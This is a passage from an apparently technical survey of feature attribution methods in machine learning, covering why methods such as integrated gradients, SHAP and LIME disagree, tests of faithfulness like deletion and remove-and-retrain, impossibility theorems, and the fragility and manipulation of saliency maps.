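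KernelSHAP instead uses the four combinations of present and absent ingredients, which make 0, 0, 0 and 1 moles of product. No linear model fits all four. KernelSHAP must match the empty flask and the full mixture exactly, so it gives each ingredient ½, and its linear model predicts half a mole of product from a single ingredient. LIME can come close to occlusion's answer on the same four combinations, because its default kernel for images would give the empty flask a weight of only 0.0003. Without the penalty on large coefficients, LIME fits the other three combinations almost perfectly, with both coefficients close to 1 and an intercept close to −1.

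### No explanation is best everywhere

A linear model that imitates f well in one neighborhood may do badly in another. Han and colleagues state this as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighborhood, its worst error is at least d in some other neighborhood of x.

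To prove this, we start with the input where the explanation is most wrong. Its error there is at least d, because no linear model has a worst error smaller than d. We then use the straight line from x to that input as the new neighborhood. The line contains that input, so the explanation's worst error on the line is at least d.

Suppose both amounts in the reaction range from 0 to 3 moles. The explanation x₁ is exact near (1, 3), but it predicts 3 moles of product at (3, 0), where there is none. The best linear model over the whole range is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¾, whose error is never more than ¾ of a mole. So d is ¾, and the line from (1, 3) to (3, 0) is a neighborhood where the explanation x₁ has a maximum error greater than d.

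The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for every purpose, but it does not imply that the choice is arbitrary. Once we fix the neighborhood and the loss, there is a best linear fit. The neighborhood in the proof may also be one that nobody cares about, such as a mixture the chemist would never make. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing.

Han and colleagues tested their account on two tabular datasets, one of life expectancy by country and one of home-equity loan applications. They altered the features that each method had scored as least important and measured how much the output changed. The methods that did best depended on how the features were altered. When the researchers set the features to zero, the output changed least for integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. When they added random noise instead, it changed least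 for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

### Which method should a user choose?

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by a criterion called model recovery, which says that if f is itself linear, the explanation should return its weights. For continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion, while integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight times the feature's value. They therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or a version of integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input for continuous data. For features that can only be present or absent, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion.

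If we judge attribution methods by whether they recover the model's weights, we settle the disagreement by choosing one of the questions. We need the weights to predict how the score would respond to a change in card use. But a lender who must explain a refusal needs to know how much the applicant's actual card use added to the score relative to other applicants, which means multiplying the weight by a difference in card use. For that lender, recovering the weights would be a poor reason to switch to the gradient.

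The account also leaves out guided backpropagation, deconvolution, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM, which are not linear fits to f in this sense. Some of them can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, as DeepLIFT did for networks A and B. When such a method disagrees with integrated gradients, the cause may be how the network computes its output rather than a difference in what the two methods measure about the output.

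### Are the methods unreliable, or are the questions different?

Krishna and colleagues lean towards the view that attribution methods disagree because they are unreliable. They suggest that the true explanation is harder to find in more complex models, so different methods may produce different false ones. This assumes that there is one true explanation. For the reaction, there are at least three correct answers, and none of the methods is wrong.

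Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view. They trace most disagreements to five choices that a method makes, often without saying so: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance backwards through a network. In their view, a disagreement tells us about the model only to the extent that the two methods share these choices. Otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model". They recommend four steps before anyone reports a disagreement:

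1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. A probability and its log odds, for example, are different outputs.
2. Compare the value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by running it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

These steps would remove many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues recorded. For instance, their comparison of the gradient with KernelSHAP would fail the second step, because the gradient has no baseline. Two exact methods that pass all the steps share every choice and usually compute the same quantity, so any remaining difference points to a bug or an approximation error. The steps are therefore useful for finding faulty calculations, but they don't help a user choose a baseline or value function.

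Other disagreements can reflect the model as well as the choices. Ward and colleagues' result on path methods implies that integrated gradients and Shapley values with the same fixed baseline must agree if the model is a sum of functions of single features. When they disagree, features must therefore interact somewhere between the baseline and the input. For the reaction, the difference between (1, 0) and (½, ½) shows that neither ingredient works without the other. But the two methods can also agree when features interact, as they do for x₁ × x₂, where both give ½ and ½.

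Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report their choices using a ten-item checklist, which includes the output, features, baseline, value function and number of samples. Readers could then see when two papers addressed different questions. Naming the method is not enough, because the same method can give conflicting results when its settings change, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out in a study of flood detection from radar images. Sarpong and Commey also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that no method can have every desirable property.

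Explanations can differ between models even when every choice about the attribution method is fixed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions on 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8 per cent the top three had nothing in common. In one example, a logistic regression had sex among its top three features and a boosted-tree model did not, although both made the same prediction. Models that agree on the data can still be different functions, so each explanation may be right about its own model. An auditor who looked at only one model's explanation could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other model.

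### Averaging explanations

Some practitioners want a single answer anyway. One participant in Krishna and colleagues' study, faced with two conflicting explanations, would have combined them.

Averaging works well against random error, such as the variation between runs of KernelSHAP, but not when methods measure different things. For the reaction with an empty flask, the average of integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion is 0.83 for A and 0.5 for B. These scores add up to 1.33 although the reaction makes 1 mole, and they aren't the answer to any of the three questions. The result also depends on which methods the user includes, since adding the gradient would move credit towards A.

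Averaging only integrated gradients and Shapley values is easier to defend. It gives attributions of ¾ and ¼, which add up to 1, and it is still an average over paths from the same baseline. But the user needs a reason other than wanting a compromise to give the straight path half the weight.

### Looking for agreement, or training for it

*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where explanations agree. For the reaction, one such region contains all mixtures with less than 1.5 moles of A and more than 1.5 moles of B. If the input and the baseline both lie in it, so does every mixture that combines their amounts, and f equals x₁ throughout. A user can then report scores without justifying the choice of method. Finding regions does not change the model or the scores, but the methods still disagree as much as before about an input whose natural baseline lies in another region.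 *GRANITE* also notes that dependence between features can cause disagreement even in a model without interactions, as with the model that used only one of two identical features.

Another option is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. The paper takes no position on whether such explanations reveal how a model works, and treats them as one of several signals for checking it. If many models fit the data about equally well, training could favor one whose explanations conflict less, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. But if the true relationship resembles the reaction, integrated gradients and Shapley values computed from an empty-flask baseline can agree only if the model gets some mixtures wrong.

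Training for agreement also doesn't help explain a model already in use, because it produces a new model. And agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since methods can miss the same things. With a black baseline, for example, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and occlusion all give black pixels zero attribution, even if the model relies on them.

It is better for most users to decide what they want to know before they choose a method. For US lenders, the official interpretation of Regulation B settles part of this decision by naming two acceptable comparison groups. When several methods suit the same question, a user can test how faithful each one is, as two of the 14 practitioners would, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that these tests also conflict with one another.

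## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that we would not need attribution methods if we knew which inputs a network relies on. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to be indirect, and a bad result may be due to the attribution, the model or the altered input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not tell these causes apart.

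Other researchers have tested attributions by deleting inputs, retraining the model without them, randomizing the model's weights, or building models whose correct attribution they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) cautions that without true attributions to check against, most metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features with baseline values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each step. The deletion score is the sum of these outputs, corresponding to the area under their curve. A lower score is better, because the output should fall fastest when the most important features are removed first. An insertion test starts with every feature at its baseline value and restores the features in the same order, so a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used both tests to evaluate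 RISE, and they are now the most popular tests of this kind.

Both tests need a baseline, and their results depend on which one is used. The table shows deletion scores for the refused applicant under two rankings of the features.

| Order of deletion | Baseline: all applicants | Baseline: just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card use, late payments, postcode | −5.44 | −2.84 |
| Late payments, card use, postcode | −5.16 | −3.36 |

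The first ranking scores better when the test replaces deleted features with the average values of all applicants, and the second when it replaces them with the average values of applicants who just passed. In each case, the better-scoring ranking came from the attribution that used the same baseline as the test. The result therefore shows only that the attribution and the test used the same comparison group.

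In *Back to the Baseline* (2024, released December 2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues found the same dependence in image classifiers. They ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 photographs, repeating the test with different baselines, such as random noise, a single color and the average of the surrounding pixels. The ranking changed so much that a researcher could favor a particular method by choosing the baseline.

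Picard and colleagues also analyze a linear model, where setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ. The first deletion affects the output at every step, the second at every step but the first, and so on. The score is therefore lowest when pixels are deleted in descending order of wᵢxᵢ, which is how gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE rank them. If the test adds random noise to pixels instead of deleting them, the expected change depends only on wᵢ, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the gradient and SmoothGrad do best. Their proof has a sign error. They assume noise between 0 and 1, which brightens pixels and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The conclusion holds for noise that darkens pixels on average. Han and colleagues had earlier found the same two groups of methods in experiments with zeros and noise.

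Insertion rankings were much steadier across 11 baselines, but worryingly, this was because the test rewards methods that quickly make an image look normal to the network. The test begins with an image that contains only the baseline, and on average 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which other researchers had proposed as a more consistent measure, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

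A more natural replacement does not solve the problem either. Suppose a classifier recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A generative model asked to fill in the deleted snow will probably paint more snow, so the classifier's output will not fall even though the attribution was right. Picard and colleagues construct a baseline image for each network by adjusting an image until the input to the network's last layer is close to zero. This removed more information than the usual baselines while keeping images closer to the training data. But every network gets a different baseline, so scores for two networks are hard to compare.

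Deletion scores remain useful when the baseline matches the comparison the user cares about. A ranking of methods is hard to interpret without a stated baseline.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues showed that much of the drop in accuracy in a deletion test can occur because the altered images are unlike those the network was trained on. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, and the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. The same type of network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

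Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new network for every attribution method:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each image with the average color.
3. Train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

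Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should cause a large drop in accuracy. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the model.

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on all three image collections and at every level of removal. They also did no better than the edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad improved none of them, and it made the results worse for the gradient and integrated gradients. Two variants did far better than random removal: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

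Squaring the scores alone raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring moves strongly negative scores from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A pixel that counts heavily against a class is still informative about it, so some of the poor results probably came from ranking pixels by signed scores.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explains. For the earlier model f = x₁, in data where x₂ is always a copy of x₁, an attribution that gives x₁ all the credit is right. But if we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score.

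Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model and that redundant inputs are a problem. They argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model, and that testing many levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy falls sharply once all the copies are gone. They also tested the method on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, removing the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, which made this ranking look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy held until they started removing the informative features.

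Song, Cha and Seo (2023) raise a different problem in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised for a 2026 workshop. Attributions that carry no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than faithful ones. For example, an image might have two pixels, each independently black or white, with the color of the first as its label. A faithful method highlights whichever pixel the model uses. A method that always highlights pixel 1, regardless of the model, gets a better ROAR result because removing pixel 1 always destroys the information about the label.

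To find out whether this happens in practice, Song and colleagues blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A second smoothing method helped in 74. On ROAD, a variant of the test meant to reduce such distortions, blurring helped in 78 comparisons and the second method in 76. Many of the improvements were small.

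The likely cause is the shape of the removed region. Networks retrained on photographs of birds reached 71 per cent accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, and 28 per cent when a single random rectangle of the same total area was removed. A network can often reconstruct a missing pixel from its neighbors, but it can't do this when the whole bird is missing. This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

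Song and colleagues still consider ROAR usable, but recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the results. Their evidence comes from images, and the bias may look different for text or tables. Even without this bias, ROAR mainly measures whether the removed inputs help to predict the label, so it is better suited to finding informative features in data than to checking an explanation of a particular model.

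### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more modest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). An explanation of what a network has learned should change if we destroy what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing general about the classes.

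Randomizing the model's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed until the randomization reached the lowest layers. These maps mostly reflect edges in the image, which is why they look so convincing. Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge, because the outline of the object often stayed visible even after full randomization.

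The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. For example, a linear model might receive four pixels with values 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the trained weights of the two bright pixels are 2 and −1, gradient times input gives 2, −1, 0 and 0. If randomization changes these weights to −1 and 2, it gives −1, 2, 0 and 0. Whether the method passes the test depends on how we measure the similarity between the two maps. Their correlation is −0.89, so by that measure the method seems to pass easily. But many people display attribution maps without their signs, and the correlation between the absolute values is 0.64, because the dark pixels score zero both times.

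Later papers raised further objections:

- The task matters. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that in typical photographs the object is the most prominent thing in the image, so maps for a trained and a random network can overlap whatever the method. Some of the original conclusions changed on tasks that they designed to avoid this.
- The order of randomization matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues showed in a 2023 paper on the shortcomings of top-down randomization that when only the upper layers are random, strongly active units in the lower layers still tend to contribute strongly to the output. A faithful map should then keep some of its original structure.
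- Noise passes the test. Binder and colleagues also found that uninformative maps, whose pixels vary independently of each other, easily get good results.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix the randomization test with two new versions. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of random speckle. The other randomizes the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex, instead of comparing two maps pixel by pixel.

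The original result against guided backpropagation still stands, and the method's treatment of negative signals provides an independent explanation for it. For other methods, the test is most useful for detecting maps that barely depend on the weights. A map that passes may still be wrong, and moderate similarity after randomization is hard to interpret.

### Models with known answers

If researchers build the model themselves, they can compare an attribution with the right answer. An older approach was to plant a pattern in the training data and assume that the trained model used it. But the model might have learned a shortcut instead, in which case a faithful attribution would look wrong.

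Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *WOMBAT* by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and pass signals between neighboring atoms. Each network detects one chemical pattern, and none made a mistake on millions of real molecules. The correct explanation of a detection is the set of atoms that form the pattern.

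Each method's score measures how well it ranked pattern atoms above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the version of the networks that always outputs 0 or 1 for a real molecule, the gradient and gradient times input scored exactly 0.5, because the output is flat around every real molecule. Integrated gradients averaged 0.999 and ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 networks. Sampled Shapley values averaged 0.989. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for graph networks, averaged 0.536.

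Integrated gradients still made mistakes. For one pattern, its ranking was imperfect in about 15 per cent of molecules. For another, it failed on only two molecules. In one of these, it scored a carbon atom outside the pattern higher than a nitrogen group inside it, although removing that carbon would not have changed the output.

A two-feature function shows how this can happen:

f = the smaller of 1 and x₁ × (1 + x₂)

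If each feature can only be 0 or 1, f always equals x₁, so x₂ is irrelevant. Integrated gradients, however, follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), along which both features equal α. The output is α + α² until it reaches 1 at α = 0.62. Up to that point, raising x₂ also raises the output, so integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 0.19 and x₁ a score of 0.81. Exact Shapley values with the same baseline are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because they use only inputs in which each feature is 0 or 1.

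The networks in *WOMBAT* behave the same way. Atoms are either present or absent in a real molecule, but along the straight line they are partly present, and an irrelevant atom can help push a neighbor's signal over a threshold. Matuszek and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by rebuilding one network with extra layers that carry a signal from every atom that has a neighbor. These extra signals don't change the output for real molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for the original network, but with the rebuilt one it did so for only 7.6 per cent of molecules.

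This is consistent with implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that agree on every input. The two networks agree on real molecules but differ on the partial molecules along the integration path. Integrated gradients describes the function correctly along that path, so we could say that its attributions are correct for molecules that cannot exist. They are still wrong for a chemist who wants to know which atoms triggered a detection.

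Known-answer tests are limited because someone still has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Matuszek and colleagues also built a more conventional network in which the pattern included an oxygen atom represented by a vector of zeros. This vector equals the baseline, so integrated gradients gave the oxygen no credit. The method also missed an atom that the network needed only as a connection. Matuszek and colleagues count both as errors but note that a different baseline or definition of the features might change the result.

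Networks with weights set by hand may also behave differently from trained ones. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often these failures occur in practice, and they warn against using their benchmark to rank methods. The benchmark is more useful for finding out why a method fails.

### When the tests disagree

Different tests often favor different attributions. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found conflicting preferences among widely used metrics. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, by researchers at the bank Capital One, looked at the kind of tabular data that lenders use. They compared Deep SHAP, a faster relative of KernelSHAP for neural networks, with KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each with four baselines, and added random scores as a control. Three metrics ranked the results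 on five datasets:

- Prediction gap: how much the output changes when we slightly alter the k features with the highest scores.
- Ablation: how quickly the model's accuracy falls as we alter features in order of their scores.
- Bottleneck distance: how similar a set of attributions is to the sets produced by the other methods.

The three rankings had little in common. To see which metrics were unreliable, the researchers started with correct attributions for a linear model and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong inputs. The score from a sound metric should get steadily worse as that share grows, but only the ablation score did.

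The other two metrics have flaws. Bottleneck distance measures agreement with other methods, so if most methods are bad, a bad one scores best. Prediction gap depends on k and on the type of alteration. In one test on spam emails, the best baseline for integrated gradients was the "opposite class" baseline for k up to 11, the training data for k from 12 to 41, and the median for larger k. With one type of noise, random scores beat integrated gradients with the median baseline. Ablation's success is encouraging, but mixing up the inputs is a crude error, so the experiment does not show that ablation can distinguish between two reasonable methods.

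Metrics can also disagree even when none is faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two metrics that apply to a selection of words. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's probability when we keep only the selected words, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when we delete them, and should be large.

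Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive. It starts at 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review contains "brilliant" or "superb" or both, and adds 0.1 for "funny". A review with all three words gets 0.9. Which single word best explains that score?

| Selected word | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
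| Brilliant | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Funny | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different but accurate answers about which word matters most. "Brilliant" matters most by sufficiency because it nearly produces the output by itself. "Funny" matters most by comprehensiveness because no other word makes up for its removal, whereas "superb" can replace "brilliant".

Shanklin and colleagues also discuss infidelity, which measures how well the scores predict the effect of changes to the input. We multiply each feature's score by the change in that feature, add up the products, and compare the total with the actual change in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two. For a linear model, the gradient has zero infidelity and weight times value generally does not, even though both are correct answers to different questions.

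Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare, what result counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting should determine these choices. As an example, they examine a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure ranks possible lists of reasons by the average Shapley value of their features, relative to a fixed baseline. The rules on refusal notices support some of the choices behind this ranking but leave others unresolved.

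Faithfulness metrics disagree partly because they measure different things, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. But remove-and-retrain scores blurred maps higher because the test is biased, which no setting would justify.

### Do attributions help people find a model's mistakes?

We can also give attributions to people and test whether they understand the model better. Many user studies don't test this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 people to judge maps from networks trained in different ways, and the participants found the maps from one training procedure more sufficient and trustworthy. Such ratings measure plausibility, since the participants could not know what the networks relied on.

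Ribeiro and colleagues ran a more direct test in their 2016 paper on LIME. They trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

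| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favorable because the cue was easy to see and name and the participants knew how classifiers go wrong. No control group looked at the same predictions twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

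In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues created image classifiers with known defects, including one that relied on the background. The attribution methods they tested highlighted the background. But when people judged whether a classifier was fit for use, they relied mostly on whether its predictions were correct, and failed to identify the defective classifiers from the attributions. An attribution can therefore be faithful enough to reveal a spurious cue without its users noticing it.

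## Proven limits and instability of attributions

A correctly computed attribution can still mislead someone who uses it to predict what a model will do. Two models can have the same attributions for an input even though slightly raising the same feature would raise one model's output and lower the other's. Attributions can also differ greatly between two inputs that look identical and get the same output.

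### Same score, opposite slopes

Suppose a lender is considering three models whose scores depend only on card use. Each score changes linearly between the points in the table. The baseline is the average card use for all applicants, 40 per cent, and the applicant's card use is 90 per cent.

| Card use | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
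| 90% (applicant) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Attribution of card use | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Because card use is the only feature, completeness assigns it the whole change in output, so its attribution is 1 in both model A and model B. But if the applicant cuts their card use to 85 per cent, their risk score falls by 0.1 in model A and rises by 0.1 in model B. Model C behaves exactly like A between 80 and 100 per cent, yet its attribution has the opposite sign.

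Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist very generally. Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within some range around its current value and the others stay fixed. Using only the attribution, the user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises as in model A or falls as in model B.

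Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that they accept the second when that one is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and any rule for choosing,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier list of axioms. If the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

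The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a flexible class, which includes functions that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Models A and B show how the proof works. Their attributions are the same, so any rule rejects "rising" with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p. We can build such a pair for any two behaviors by keeping each behavior inside the range and changing the function outside it until the attribution has the value we want. The range can be as narrow as we like, whereas Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a failure only in some neighborhood.

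### Are such models common?

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took the models f = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. They state that the signs differ for 25 to 50 per cent of models whenever the average of xⁿ over the baseline lies between ½ and 1, but this needs a further condition on the baseline. With n = 2 and a baseline equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the signs differ for 31 per cent of models. With the baseline fixed at 0.8, the average of x² is the same, but the signs differ for only 2 per cent, because the change in output over such a short distance is a good guide to the slope.

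Their experiments used five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three collections of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and picked 20 test inputs. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then tested how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature led to a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

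SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, as expected when the questions concern behavior close to the input. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. These results suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. However, the networks were small, and the image tests changed one pixel at a time, while people rarely want to know the effect of a single pixel.

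A score of zero is no safer to interpret than a positive one. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem covers continuous features, and a rule either applies or doesn't, but the inference can fail for rules too. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two rules applies and 0 otherwise. If both apply and the baseline is a trial with neither, each rule raises the output by 1 when we add it first and lowers it by 1 when we add it second. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0 for each rule, yet dropping either rule would change the output from 0 to 1.

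### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To learn whether the applicant should cut their card use, the lender can run the model once more with 85 per cent instead of 90, which is enough to distinguish model A from model B.

More open-ended questions take more queries. Suppose we want to know whether the output responds to a feature anywhere in a range, and a response would be visible in a share p of that range. Then n random queries detect a response with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, without false alarms. If p is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90 per cent chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5 per cent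 moves the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output never changes faster than the input, roughly 20,000 queries give about a 90 per cent chance of detection.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem doesn't apply if the lender knows that the model is linear. Dividing the attribution for card use by card use's distance from the baseline then gives its weight, which predicts the effect of any change in card use. The gradient also remains reliable for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient alone. Methods that satisfy completeness and linearity aren't guaranteed to be reliable even for tiny changes, because their scores still depend on the model's output at a distant baseline.

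The theorem also doesn't invalidate the comparison with the baseline. In model B, heavy card use explains why the applicant scores worse than the average applicant, so the lender can give it as a reason for refusal. But that reason doesn't justify advising the applicant to use the card a little less.

Some later papers misreport the result. Sarpong and Commey, for example, take it to mean that no method can have every desirable property, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable. But integrated gradients satisfies both properties named in the theorem. The theorem limits what users can infer from the scores of such methods, even when the methods agree. Every method that satisfies completeness gives the same scores for models A, B and C.

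Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results to the gradient. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. This is consistent with the gradient's success with very small changes, because the slope at one point describes the function there but leaves it almost unrestricted elsewhere. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, and discuss how to modify the algorithms to meet them.

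### Small changes to the input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for imperceptible changes to photographs that altered the attributions but not the predicted label. They tested the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly.

Even randomly making every pixel lighter or darker by 8 levels left, on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps changed little, so a person looking at them would notice less than this figure suggests. Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. In a picture of a truck, they moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

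Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, found a similar pair of pictures of a bull mastiff. The network gave that breed a probability of 0.7308 for one picture and 0.7307 for the other, but the two saliency maps were very different.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps in such a pair can be correct. For f = max(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (0, 1) at the input (1, 1.001) and (1, 0) at (1.001, 1), and each accurately describes the function at its input. Here the instability comes from the model, but it is still a problem for a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, because a trivial difference between two scans could change the decision.

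Requiring an explanation to be stable can make it less accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a theorem by Fokkema and colleagues about explanations of how people can change a decision. The best direction of change switches abruptly at some inputs, so an explanation that varies continuously must be wrong near those inputs.

### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made attribution maps match targets of their choice. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map for a cat. In another case, the map contained the text "this explanation was manipulated". They used gradient descent on the image to minimize

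‖h(x + δ) − target map‖² + γ × ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here h is the attribution, δ is the change to the image, and f stands for the outputs for all classes. The number γ sets how heavily the search penalizes changes in those outputs. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero for a ReLU except at its kink, so Dombrowski and colleagues temporarily replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation called softplus:

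softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β makes the approximation closer. The attack worked on six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. For each method, 100 altered images were tested on the original network, and none of the predicted classes changed.

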